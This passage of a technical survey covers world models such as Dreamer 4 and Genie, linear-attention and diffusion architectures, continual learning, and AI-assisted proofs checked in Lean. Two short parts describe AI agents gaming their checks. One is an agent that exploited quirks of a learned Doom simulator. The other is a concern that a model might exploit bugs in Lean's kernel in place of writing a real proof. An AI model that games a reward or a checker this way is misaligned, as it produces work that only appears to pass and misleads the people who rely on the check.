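DreamerV3 still had to make many of its mistakes in the real game. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), did not practise in the real game at all. It had to learn the diamond task from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing with a mouse and keyboard.

Training had three phases. First, a world model with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the recorded video. It generates each frame from random noise, which it removes in four steps. It also adds a little noise to the earlier frames it works from, which makes it less sensitive to small errors in its own output. Next, the model learned to predict the players' actions and rewards, so it could imitate the players. Finally, the researchers froze the main network and used RL to improve a small policy network on sequences generated by the world model.

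They then ran each agent in 1,000 new worlds for an hour of game time. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which involves some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained an item:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, fine-tuned | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
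| Imitation starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, with imagined practice | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in only seven games, so its true success rate could be from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The iron pickaxe results are better evidence for the method. Practice inside the learned simulator raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time from 17 minutes to 13.

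The Gemma 3 agent is a VLA built on a Google vision-language model, so this is close to a matched comparison with an LLM-based agent. Both imitators learned from the same recordings. Gemma had far more pretraining, but the world model was the better starting point, at 16.9% against 11.2%. This result comes from one game and one fairly modest language model. The gap between 11.2% and 29.0% is less informative because the Gemma agent had no chance to practise.

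Dreamer 4 also used about 100 times less data than VPT, which learned from 270,000 hours of web video labelled with guessed mouse and keyboard actions. The world model was not the only reason it needed less data. A plain imitator trained from scratch on the smaller dataset made a wooden pickaxe in 34% of games, while VPT never made one.

People also wrote the long-term plan, a list of 25 steps that guided Dreamer 4 during the test, from chopping logs to mining the diamond. The imitator built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of games without such instructions, compared with 16.9% with them. An LLM could easily write this list, so the two kinds of model look more complementary than competing here.

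A person tested the world model itself by trying to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and five in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model. Oasis tended to fill the scene with structures that nobody had built after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed into something else in it.

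When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, the model still gained at least 85% of the accuracy that the full set of actions would have added. Internet videos don't come with a record of the actions behind them, so a model that needs few such records could learn from far more material.

### Interactive video models

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a new world for each prompt. Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a text description into a scene that a user can move through. It generates one frame at a time from the user's actions and up to a minute of earlier frames, and its worlds stay consistent for "multiple minutes" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*). Genie 4, from October 2026, adds sound and lets users change the world by typing a request. Its sessions last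 about two minutes, up from one (gen-ai.news, *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences*, 2026). Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive plan in November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

An agent can use such a world much as a person does, by receiving a frame, choosing an action and receiving the next frame. The video model doesn't supply a goal or a score, so SIMA 2, DeepMind's game-playing agent, relies on a Gemini model to propose tasks and estimate how well it did. SIMA 2 is itself built on Gemini, so here the world model is used to train an agent based on an LLM.

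An agent can learn only what its simulated world allows it to do. Genie 3 supports movement and one general-purpose "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues could not include it in their Minecraft comparison. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) reports that interactions between several agents remained a research problem. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that current systems are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", a comparison to OpenAI's 2019 language model. The best training data would be first-person video of everyday tasks, and startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

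World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raises a more basic objection in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). The paper calls Genie 3 a renderer, which produces "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look flawless from the air but become incoherent when somebody tries to drive through it. Training a robot or designing a building requires a simulator, which tracks the shapes, positions and physical properties of objects. World Labs has a commercial interest in this distinction because its product, Marble, generates three-dimensional shapes that a physics engine can use.

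A Google researcher describes Genie differently in the company's *Ask a Techspert*, saying that the model simulates the dynamics of a scene from end to end, without a game engine, so a ball on the floor will roll when the user bumps into it. That answers part of the objection, but a model can make a ball roll convincingly without keeping track of where it was. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, Google acknowledges that objects and details in Genie 4 can drift. The article gives the hypothetical example of a castle that gains an extra tower while the player is looking elsewhere. A film-maker planning a shot could probably tolerate such drift, but it would make the simulator unsuitable for training a robot to remember where it left a cup.

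Dreamer 4 is stronger evidence than any Genie demonstration that a simulator can be useful without explicit geometry. Neither model represents geometry explicitly, but practice inside Dreamer 4 improved a policy that then worked in the real game. Explicit geometry also has problems, and World Labs warns that generated shapes may pass through themselves or have the wrong scale, which produces nonsensical physics. World Labs also expects the categories of world model to merge, because rendering a cup, predicting its fall and planning to pick it up draw on much the same knowledge.

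### World models made of rules

A model written as rules doesn't drift if the rules are right. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to turn an image of a grid into statements such as "the agent is in row 1, column 2". Hand-written logical rules then compute what follows from each action. They compared this system with LeWM, a small JEPA model that learns to make these predictions itself.

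In one puzzle, the agent has to press a button to open a door and then reach a goal without touching lava. After training, the researchers changed the door so that it opened and closed at every step. The rule-based model solved 94.9% of these puzzles and LeWM solved 7.2%. In another game, where the agent slides on ice, the rule-based model found the shortest solution every time, while LeWM found it 3.6% of the time. LeWM recognised the objects in a single image as well as the rule-based model, but its errors built up as it predicted further ahead.

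The changed-door test was hardly a fair comparison, because the researchers gave the new rule to only one of the two systems. It does show how easily people can correct a model made of rules. The harder problem is how to obtain the rules when nobody knows them all in advance.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, had an LLM write them. A small language model estimates the probability *p* of each possible next state in a text-based environment. GPT-5-mini studies its mistakes and writes short Python functions to correct them, and the system keeps a function only if it improves accuracy on a set of development questions. Each function scores the candidates, and the weighted total *E* adjusts the probabilities:

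$$\tilde p_i = p_i\,e^{\gamma E_i}$$

The scale γ is normally large enough for a single score of −1, the strongest objection, to overturn the language model's top choice. If the model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, γ is about 3.2, and a score of −1 cuts the top choice's 0.9 to about 0.04.

On ScienceWorld, a set of simple science tasks, a language model with 1 billion parameters predicted the right outcome 61.7% of the time after training on 45% of the data. The rules alone scored 54.7%. The combination scored 68.3%, above the 64.4% that the language model reached with all the data. In a simulated online shop, the combination scored 92.2% and a fully trained language model 47.5%, but the rules alone scored 91.5%, so adding the language model gained only 0.7 percentage points. The value of combining them depends on how much of the environment short programs can describe.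 The tests were mostly multiple-choice predictions, which are easier than running a whole simulation.

AXIOM, which the company VERSES introduced in 2025, learns its structure without an LLM. It assumes that a scene consists of objects, each with a position, a shape and a colour, and describes their motion with simple linear rules. It adds a rule when no existing one fits and merges redundant ones, without using gradient descent. On ten small arcade-style games, with only 10,000 steps of play in each, it matched or beat DreamerV3. The VERSES researchers designed the games, with plain coloured shapes that suit AXIOM's assumptions. A network that has to discover objects for itself starts at a disadvantage with so little experience, but it may do better in scenes that don't divide neatly into objects.

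### Exploiting the model's mistakes

An agent that practises in a learned simulator looks for the highest predicted reward, so it will also find places where the prediction is too high. Real practice doesn't have this problem. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are equally good in reality, and the model's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan that looks best will seem about 25 points better than it is. Searching more plans or using a more capable policy makes this worse.

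David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw an extreme case of an agent exploiting its simulator's flaws in 2018, when they trained one to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the game Doom. When they turned down the model's randomness, its monsters stopped shooting. The agent survived for almost the maximum time in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. Making the model less predictable removed much of the problem, because the agent could no longer rely on the model's quirks.

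DreamerV3 guards against strategies that work only in imagination by regularly returning to the real game, where they fail and the failures become training data. Dreamer 4 can't test its strategies this way. Instead, it starts each imagined sequence from a recorded situation and penalises the policy for moving too far from what human players did. This probably helps keep the policy in situations where the model is accurate, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on those players.

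There is less evidence of transfer to new domains. DreamerV3 used the same settings for every task, but each agent was trained from scratch. Dreamer 4 went a little further. Its world model learned the effects of mouse and keyboard actions in Minecraft's ordinary landscape, then predicted their effects in the game's lava-filled underworld with at least 76% of the benefit of full training. However, its training included videos of the underworld, and in an earlier experiment without them its predictions there were poor. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on 180 hours of robot recordings, and people could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects or flip over a bowl. The researchers did not train a policy in this simulation and test it on a real arm.

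## Other architectures and continual learning methods compared with transformers

Unlike world models and RL, which change what a network learns from, other proposals change the network itself, often because attention needs a lot of computation and memory for long texts. In a text of *n* tokens, an attention layer compares each token with itself and every earlier one, which makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens, 2 million for 2,000, and 8.2 billion for 128,000, which is about the length of a novel. The network must also store the keys and values of all those tokens and read them again for each new token it writes.

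### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention replaces this growing store with a matrix *S* that stays the same size. The network still computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* for each token, but it uses them to update the matrix and then read from it:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_t q_t$$

The product of the value *v* and the key *k* stores the association between them, and α, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks older entries. Processing twice as much text takes only twice as much computation. State-space models such as Mamba-2 were developed from equations for systems that change over time, but their update is very similar.

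A memory like this loses detail in two ways. First, a query that matches a stored key returns that key's value plus part of every other value whose key is similar. If all keys have length one and two of them have a dot product of 0.3, reading one adds 30% of the other's value. With 128-dimensional keys, at most 128 keys can avoid this overlap completely. Second, entries fade. If α is always 0.999, an entry has 14% of its strength left after 2,000 tokens.

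Gated DeltaNet, a popular variant, uses the delta rule, which corrects old entries as well as adding new ones:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The bracket is the difference between the new value and what the memory currently returns for that key. Suppose a text gives a ticket price as 20 and later as 25. Without fading, the simpler rule adds the entries together and returns 45. The delta rule with β at 1 adds only the difference, 5, and returns 25.

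### Good benchmark scores, poor recall

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compared transformers with three kinds of linear model: Mamba-2, an improved version of Gated DeltaNet, and an improved version of the simpler gated linear attention. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of the same data. Half of the models also had Canon layers, a lightweight addition that mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it.

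On 13 standard benchmarks, the linear models did at least as well as transformers. With Canon layers, the 8-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet averaged 68.2, gated linear attention 68.0 and the transformer 67.7. Allen-Zhu then tested recall with five sentences that each gave a person's year of birth, scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text. The models had to give the first person's year, and guessing would score 20%. Without the unrelated text, every model got at least 99% right. With 2,000 tokens of it, both 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed above 97%, but the best linear model of that size fell to 68%. With 4,000 tokens, the best transformer scored 95% and the best linear model 50%.

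Many papers report near-perfect recall for linear models because they use an easier test, in which the model must find one sentence about a "special magic number". That sentence stands out from the rest of the text more than a year of birth does.

The memory was probably large enough, since each layer of the larger models stored about a million numbers. Allen-Zhu suggests that the models had not learned what to keep. The question comes last, so a linear model has to preserve facts before the input reveals which one will matter, while a transformer keeps everything. Longer training or better data might therefore narrow the gap.

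Canon layers also changed how the linear models compared. Gated DeltaNet led gated linear attention by up to 1.1 points without them, but the gap was at most 0.3 points with them, so much of the delta rule's apparent advantage on these benchmarks came from mixing neighbouring tokens. The transformer improved too, and the largest one with Canon layers needed about 30% less training text to reach the plain transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

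No architecture was good at combining two facts without writing out the step between them. When the text said that Bob was born in the same year as Ann and gave Ann's birth year, most models did little better than guessing at Bob's.

### Why hybrids keep some attention

Hybrid models use mostly linear layers and keep a few attention layers, mainly for recall. According to *FG²-GDN* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi Linear has three linear layers for each attention layer, which cuts the growing store of keys and values by about three quarters. Ring-flash-linear-2.0 has seven. Its developers report in *Every Attention Matters* (2025) that hybrids consistently had lower training loss than pure attention models when trained with the same amount of computation. Other released hybrids include Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Falcon-H1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, which use Mamba-2. All of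 these models have open weights. The developers of the leading closed models publish little about their architectures, so it is hard to know how widely hybrids are used.

Recall in a hybrid model depends heavily on its few attention layers, and *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on chains of reasoning can damage that recall. A better linear memory can still save space. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) compared making a hybrid's linear memory four times as large with doubling its store of keys and values. The larger linear memory gave better predictions and about the same recall, while the larger store needed almost twice as much memory at 64,000 tokens.

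Some hybrids use attention only over a sliding window of the most recent text, so their memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, tested this design in models with 3 billion parameters and a window of about 8,000 tokens. In a text of 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention found a hidden number 86% of the time, and Gated DeltaNet with a sliding window found it 5% of the time. The window covers about 6% of such a text, so Gated DeltaNet's linear memory seems to have added nothing to exact recall. A model with one full attention layer for every five sliding-window layers found the number 29% of the time, compared with 99% in a text of 32,000 tokens.

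Linear attention starts to be faster than full attention at about 8,000 tokens, according to earlier work cited in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026). It therefore helps little in short conversations and more with long documents and agents that work for hours, where a forgotten detail can also do the most damage. A hybrid trained to predict the next token is still an LLM, and developers can convert an existing transformer into a hybrid, as *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes.

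### Writing several tokens at once

Diffusion language models can write several tokens in each pass through the network, while next-token models need a full pass for every token. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens, and the network predicts them from the visible ones on either side. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks, fills in the tokens it gives the highest probability, and repeats until no blanks remain. Filling 32 blanks four at a time takes eight passes instead of 32. But tokens chosen in the same pass may not fit together. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely in a two-word gap, the model may write "New Angeles".

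Most large diffusion models now write text in consecutive blocks of 4 to 32 tokens, using diffusion only within each block. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters to measure how much more computing diffusion needs to predict text as well as autoregressive models do. A widely quoted estimate was 16 times as much, and with the same scoring method they got 17.8. That method scores a model as if it filled blanks in random order, which it never does in use. Scoring the model in the order it does use lowered the figure to 12.8.

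Changes to the models reduced the gap further. With blocks of 32 tokens, and separate parts of the network for reading finished text and filling blanks, diffusion needed 7.8 times as much computing as next-token prediction. With blocks of four, it needed 3.0 times as much. Smaller blocks reduce the potential speed, however, because a block of four yields at most four tokens per pass, and a block of one is the same as next-token prediction. At the largest budget tested, a next-token model typically gave the correct token about 30% more probability than a diffusion model with blocks of 16.

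In a small test with identical data, training steps and model dimensions, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that a diffusion model wrote more varied but less fluent text than a next-token model. Each model produced 1,000 samples, and 93.4% of the diffusion samples had unique openings, compared with 3.3% of the next-token samples. Diffusion may have an advantage when training text is scarce. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which it eventually overtook next-token prediction when both trained on the same text many times.

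According to Wang and colleagues, open-weight diffusion models reportedly generate text about 2.5 times as fast as next-token models at similar accuracy, and commercial systems up to ten times as fast. Much of this speedup comes from using computing capacity that next-token models leave idle. An H100 chip can do about 300 operations for each byte it reads from memory, so it must process roughly 300 tokens at once to use its full capacity. A diffusion model serving eight users with blocks of 32 tokens comes close to that number. A next-token model can reach it by serving 300 requests simultaneously, so speeds measured on a single request can be misleading. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) therefore measures speed for both single and simultaneous requests. It also adds diffusion to Qwen3-8B, an existing LLM, and uses next-token prediction to verify the output.

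According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), it is still unclear whether diffusion can make models more intelligent as well as faster. Speed could help indirectly, because a faster model can write a longer chain of reasoning in the same time.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

None of these architectures learns anything lasting after release if its developers freeze the weights. Continual learning keeps changing the weights, which causes two problems. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. The other is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning.

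Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. They paired its 1,000 categories to make half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. Their networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The later tasks were no harder than the early ones, so the networks had become worse at learning.

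The same thing can happen without any change of task. A simulated ant trained with RL improved at walking for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every time. Most of the units in its network had stopped responding.

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare, Sutton and colleagues developed, trains a network in the usual way but also resets a tiny share of its least useful units at each step. It estimates a unit's usefulness from how active the unit is and how strongly it affects the next layer. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, while its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't immediately disturb the network. In one experiment, a network received new picture categories five at a time. After 100 categories, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all of them, a loss that continual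 backpropagation eliminated.

Dohare and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that lasting learning needs a source of randomness. A standard penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, kept a network improving for at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks, though it did less well than continual backpropagation on the ant task.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that small language models, with 5 to 314 million parameters, also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. The models were trained on a series of languages and then tested on how well they learned Vietnamese. Larger models lost plasticity later, but the delay grew more slowly than their size. Oak Lab, Sutton's company, is aiming for a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning.

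Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the 2024 experiments don't show this. When Dohare and colleagues added new image categories, they kept training on the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. Continual backpropagation resets little-used units, but this doesn't stop ordinary training from overwriting the others. Resetting a unit that has been idle lately may also erase knowledge that would be useful later.

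### Changing weights while reading

A linear memory with the delta rule learns in a small way as it reads, because each update is one step of gradient descent on the error in recalling a value from its key. *Federated Nested Learning* (2026) derives the rule this way for Titans, a Google architecture whose original version uses a small neural network as its memory. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, found that the memory reduced the information lost when the model read a text in chunks. It also found that updating the memory was not enough for useful learning when the rest of the network was frozen.

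Test-time training can also change a model's ordinary weights. In Tandon and colleagues' version, the model takes one gradient step on its own prediction errors after every *b* tokens:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{old}}-\eta\cdot\frac{\nabla\ell_1(W_{\text{old}})+\cdots+\nabla\ell_b(W_{\text{old}})}{b}$$

*W* is the weights that change, η is the step size and ℓ is the error on one token. With *b* at about 1,000, the model takes 128 steps on a text of 128,000 tokens. Sliding-window attention handles the latest 8,000 tokens, and the changing weights have to store information from all earlier ones. Only the last quarter of the layers change, and each has an extra fixed part to protect what it learned in pretraining. During pretraining, the researchers measured errors after these updates, so the model learned starting weights that adapt well.

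Tandon and colleagues' largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. At 128,000 tokens it predicted text better than full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. Most of the gain in prediction came early in the text, however, and the model found a number hidden in the text only 5% of the time, the same as Gated DeltaNet. The researchers accept this trade-off and compare the model to a student who learns from a lecture without remembering its first word.

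*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes that parts of a network learn at several different speeds. A transformer has only two, since attention responds to every token and its weights stay fixed after training. The paper's architecture, Hope, adds blocks that update at intervals in between, such as every 512 or 2,000 tokens. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but forget sooner.

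In one test, models studied Manchu and Kalamang one after the other and then translated both into English. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had gained, while a version of Hope with three extra levels did almost as well as a model that had studied each language separately. The largest models in the study were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers modified and trained on a further 15 billion tokens. They also trained smaller models from scratch, with these results:

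| Test (% correct) | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of language benchmarks | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Finding a hidden number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Finding one of several hidden lines in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

The benchmark averages come from models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu notes that careful tuning can erase most differences between architectures at that scale, so Hope's lead is weak evidence that its architecture is better. The recall results follow the same pattern as those of the linear models. Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network of limited capacity has to forget some things to make room for others.

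Much of this learning is also temporary. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes test-time memory as specific to one sequence, while the model's underlying parameters stay fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that some researchers are trying to make the changes last, for example with a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into long-term weights.

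### Long context and written notes

Today's LLMs can work with frozen weights because they can read a long context and save notes for later. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weight update could do a similar job. They gave Qwen3 models of three sizes invented facts and made a single small update to the weights. The models then assigned more probability to the right answers, but never produced one when asked an open question. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand greatly reduces the measured error, yet the model will still say something else. One update is a weak form of training, so the result doesn't rule out better methods.

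Song and colleagues also reviewed 24 papers on test-time training and related methods. Most of the papers showed that a model had adapted to its current text or task, but did not test whether it could use a fact from one conversation much later. Song and colleagues argue that any claim of lasting memory needs a comparison with a model that has the same information in its context or in stored notes.

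Notes suit individual facts better than weight updates do. They preserve exact wording, users can read and delete them, and they still work when the developer replaces the model. Personal weight updates would require separate weights for each user, and removing a single fact from those weights is difficult. But notes help only if the system records the right information and finds it again. They are also a poor way to store a skill built from thousands of small corrections, such as a translator's sense of what one client likes. Behrouz and colleagues' translation test is some evidence that changing weights helps with this kind of learning, though its baseline had the material only in its context and could not take notes.

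## Neurosymbolic systems in mathematics and algorithm discovery

Neurosymbolic systems do part of their reasoning with explicit symbols and rules, whereas weight updates and written notes leave all of it to the neural network. This approach suits mathematics, whose rules are already written down. In 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, usually with a proof-checking program at some stage. How far these results support neurosymbolic AI over LLMs alone depends on what the neural and symbolic parts each did.

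### Three ways to join a network to rules

In the simplest arrangement, **a network proposes answers and a symbolic program checks them**. The network can be wrong most of the time and still be useful if checking is fast and reliable. When factoring 8,051, for example, it might make dozens of wrong guesses before it tries 83, and a single division then confirms that 8,051 = 83 × 97.

Alternatively, **a network translates a problem for a solver**, a program that works out what follows from a set of formal statements. An LLM might translate a school's timetable requirements from English into formal constraints. The solver then finds a timetable that meets them all, or proves that none exists. It makes no logical errors, but it can't detect a bad translation. If a menu offers "soup or salad" and the LLM uses the logician's "or", which allows both, the solver will treat ordering both as allowed.

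Rules can also enter **the training itself**. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, learned to read handwritten digits from their sums. Each training example had two images and a total, and nobody labelled the individual digits. The network gives each image a probability of being each digit, and a logic program adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that make the total:

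$$P(\text{sum}=3)=p_1(0)\,p_2(3)+p_1(1)\,p_2(2)+p_1(2)\,p_2(1)+p_1(3)\,p_2(0)$$

Suppose the network gives the first image a 70% probability of being a 1 and 30% of being a 2, and the second image a 60% probability of being a 2 and 40% of being a 1. The probability of a sum of 3 is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. If the true total is 3, training raises this probability. It increases at a rate of 0.6 with the probability that the first image is a 1, but at only 0.4 with the probability that it is a 2, so the network moves towards reading a 1 followed by a 2. Over thousands of sums, it learns to recognise the digits without having to learn addition.

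However, a network can satisfy the rules while misreading the digits. If every training pair consisted of a 1 and a 2, the network could swap the two labels and still get every total right. The calculation also grows quickly with the length of the numbers. Two single digits have 100 combinations and two four-digit numbers have 100 million, though a program can avoid going through them all with a shortcut such as adding column by column.

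### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the mathematical results of 2026 involve Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean shows what is known and what remains to be proved, called the goal. The user, human or AI, enters commands called tactics, and each tactic must reduce the goal to simpler ones by a valid rule. For example, to prove that the whole numbers from 0 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, the user can enter the induction tactic, which replaces the goal with two others: that the formula holds for 0, and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

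A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof, so errors elsewhere in Lean shouldn't let a false theorem through. But the kernel can have bugs too. AI models became good at finding them in 2026, and some users worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. He still wrote a new checker, which comes with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false proof.

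New proofs in Lean can cite anything in its shared library, Mathlib. The library contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took a team led by Hales about 20 work-years. LLMs have since made formalisation fast. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its model had generated in 11 days. The model followed a 1995 exposition of the known proof rather than discovering one itself (Xena, *FLT*, 2026).

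Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone has to read the statement and decide whether it means what the mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

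### AlphaProof and the Olympiads

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to Lean, with tactics in place of chess moves. Training required far more problems than people had formalised, so a Gemini model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language, each in many versions, producing some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem was usually still a well-defined statement, so AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove it.

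A network with 3 billion parameters was pretrained on code and mathematics, then fine-tuned on human proofs from Mathlib. Given the current goals, it generated tactics and estimated how many more steps the proof needed. A tree search tried the promising tactics, and Lean rejected the invalid ones and computed the new goals. Unlike a chess move, a tactic can split one goal into several that must all be proved, so the search scored such a position by its hardest goal. Each completed proof or disproof became training data, and the improved network could then solve harder problems.

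For problems that remained unsolved, AlphaProof generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and ran the whole learning loop on them until it could solve the original.

DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three. Other systems had overtaken AlphaProof by the time *Nature* published the details, in November 2025 according to the timeline on the Lean website.

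At the 2025 Olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit, and human graders marked the answers. Harmonic's Aristotle system, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems. Systems that wrote formal proofs were therefore still competitive at Olympiad mathematics, but within a year formal proof had stopped being necessary.

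### The research results of 2026

Unlike Olympiad problems, research problems may have no known solution. The clearest account of an AI system solving a major research problem concerns the Navier–Stokes proof mentioned earlier, which OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents both as a written paper and in Lean. According to the company's timetable, quoted by Willison (2026) in a blog post of the same title, the agents had their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours formalising and verifying it, so Lean was used mainly after the discovery.

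A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted, a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of that region. That result took a special effort, but the average result used only about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

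About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. The model could therefore write hundreds of research papers without a finished formal proof, but the error in these three went uncaught before release. OpenAI says it will add formalisations "as we obtain them", which also suggests that formalisation mostly followed the proofs.

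The Riemann hypothesis states that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part one half. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he found with Claude. The proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a broader family of functions. The timeline in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, runs from an idea from OpenAI's October release to 16 November.

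In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes steering the work towards combining two ideas that had already succeeded in a simpler setting. Claude then went beyond what he could follow in detail. It proposed, for example, chaining √*X* theta lifts for a sum over prime powers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would need a chain of a thousand. Theta lifts carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. A proof checker can't make this kind of creative mathematical choice. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that he could not tell how much of Alpöge's record came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power.

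Lean mattered more here than in the Navier–Stokes case, because no person had read the whole argument. Alpöge released only the code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

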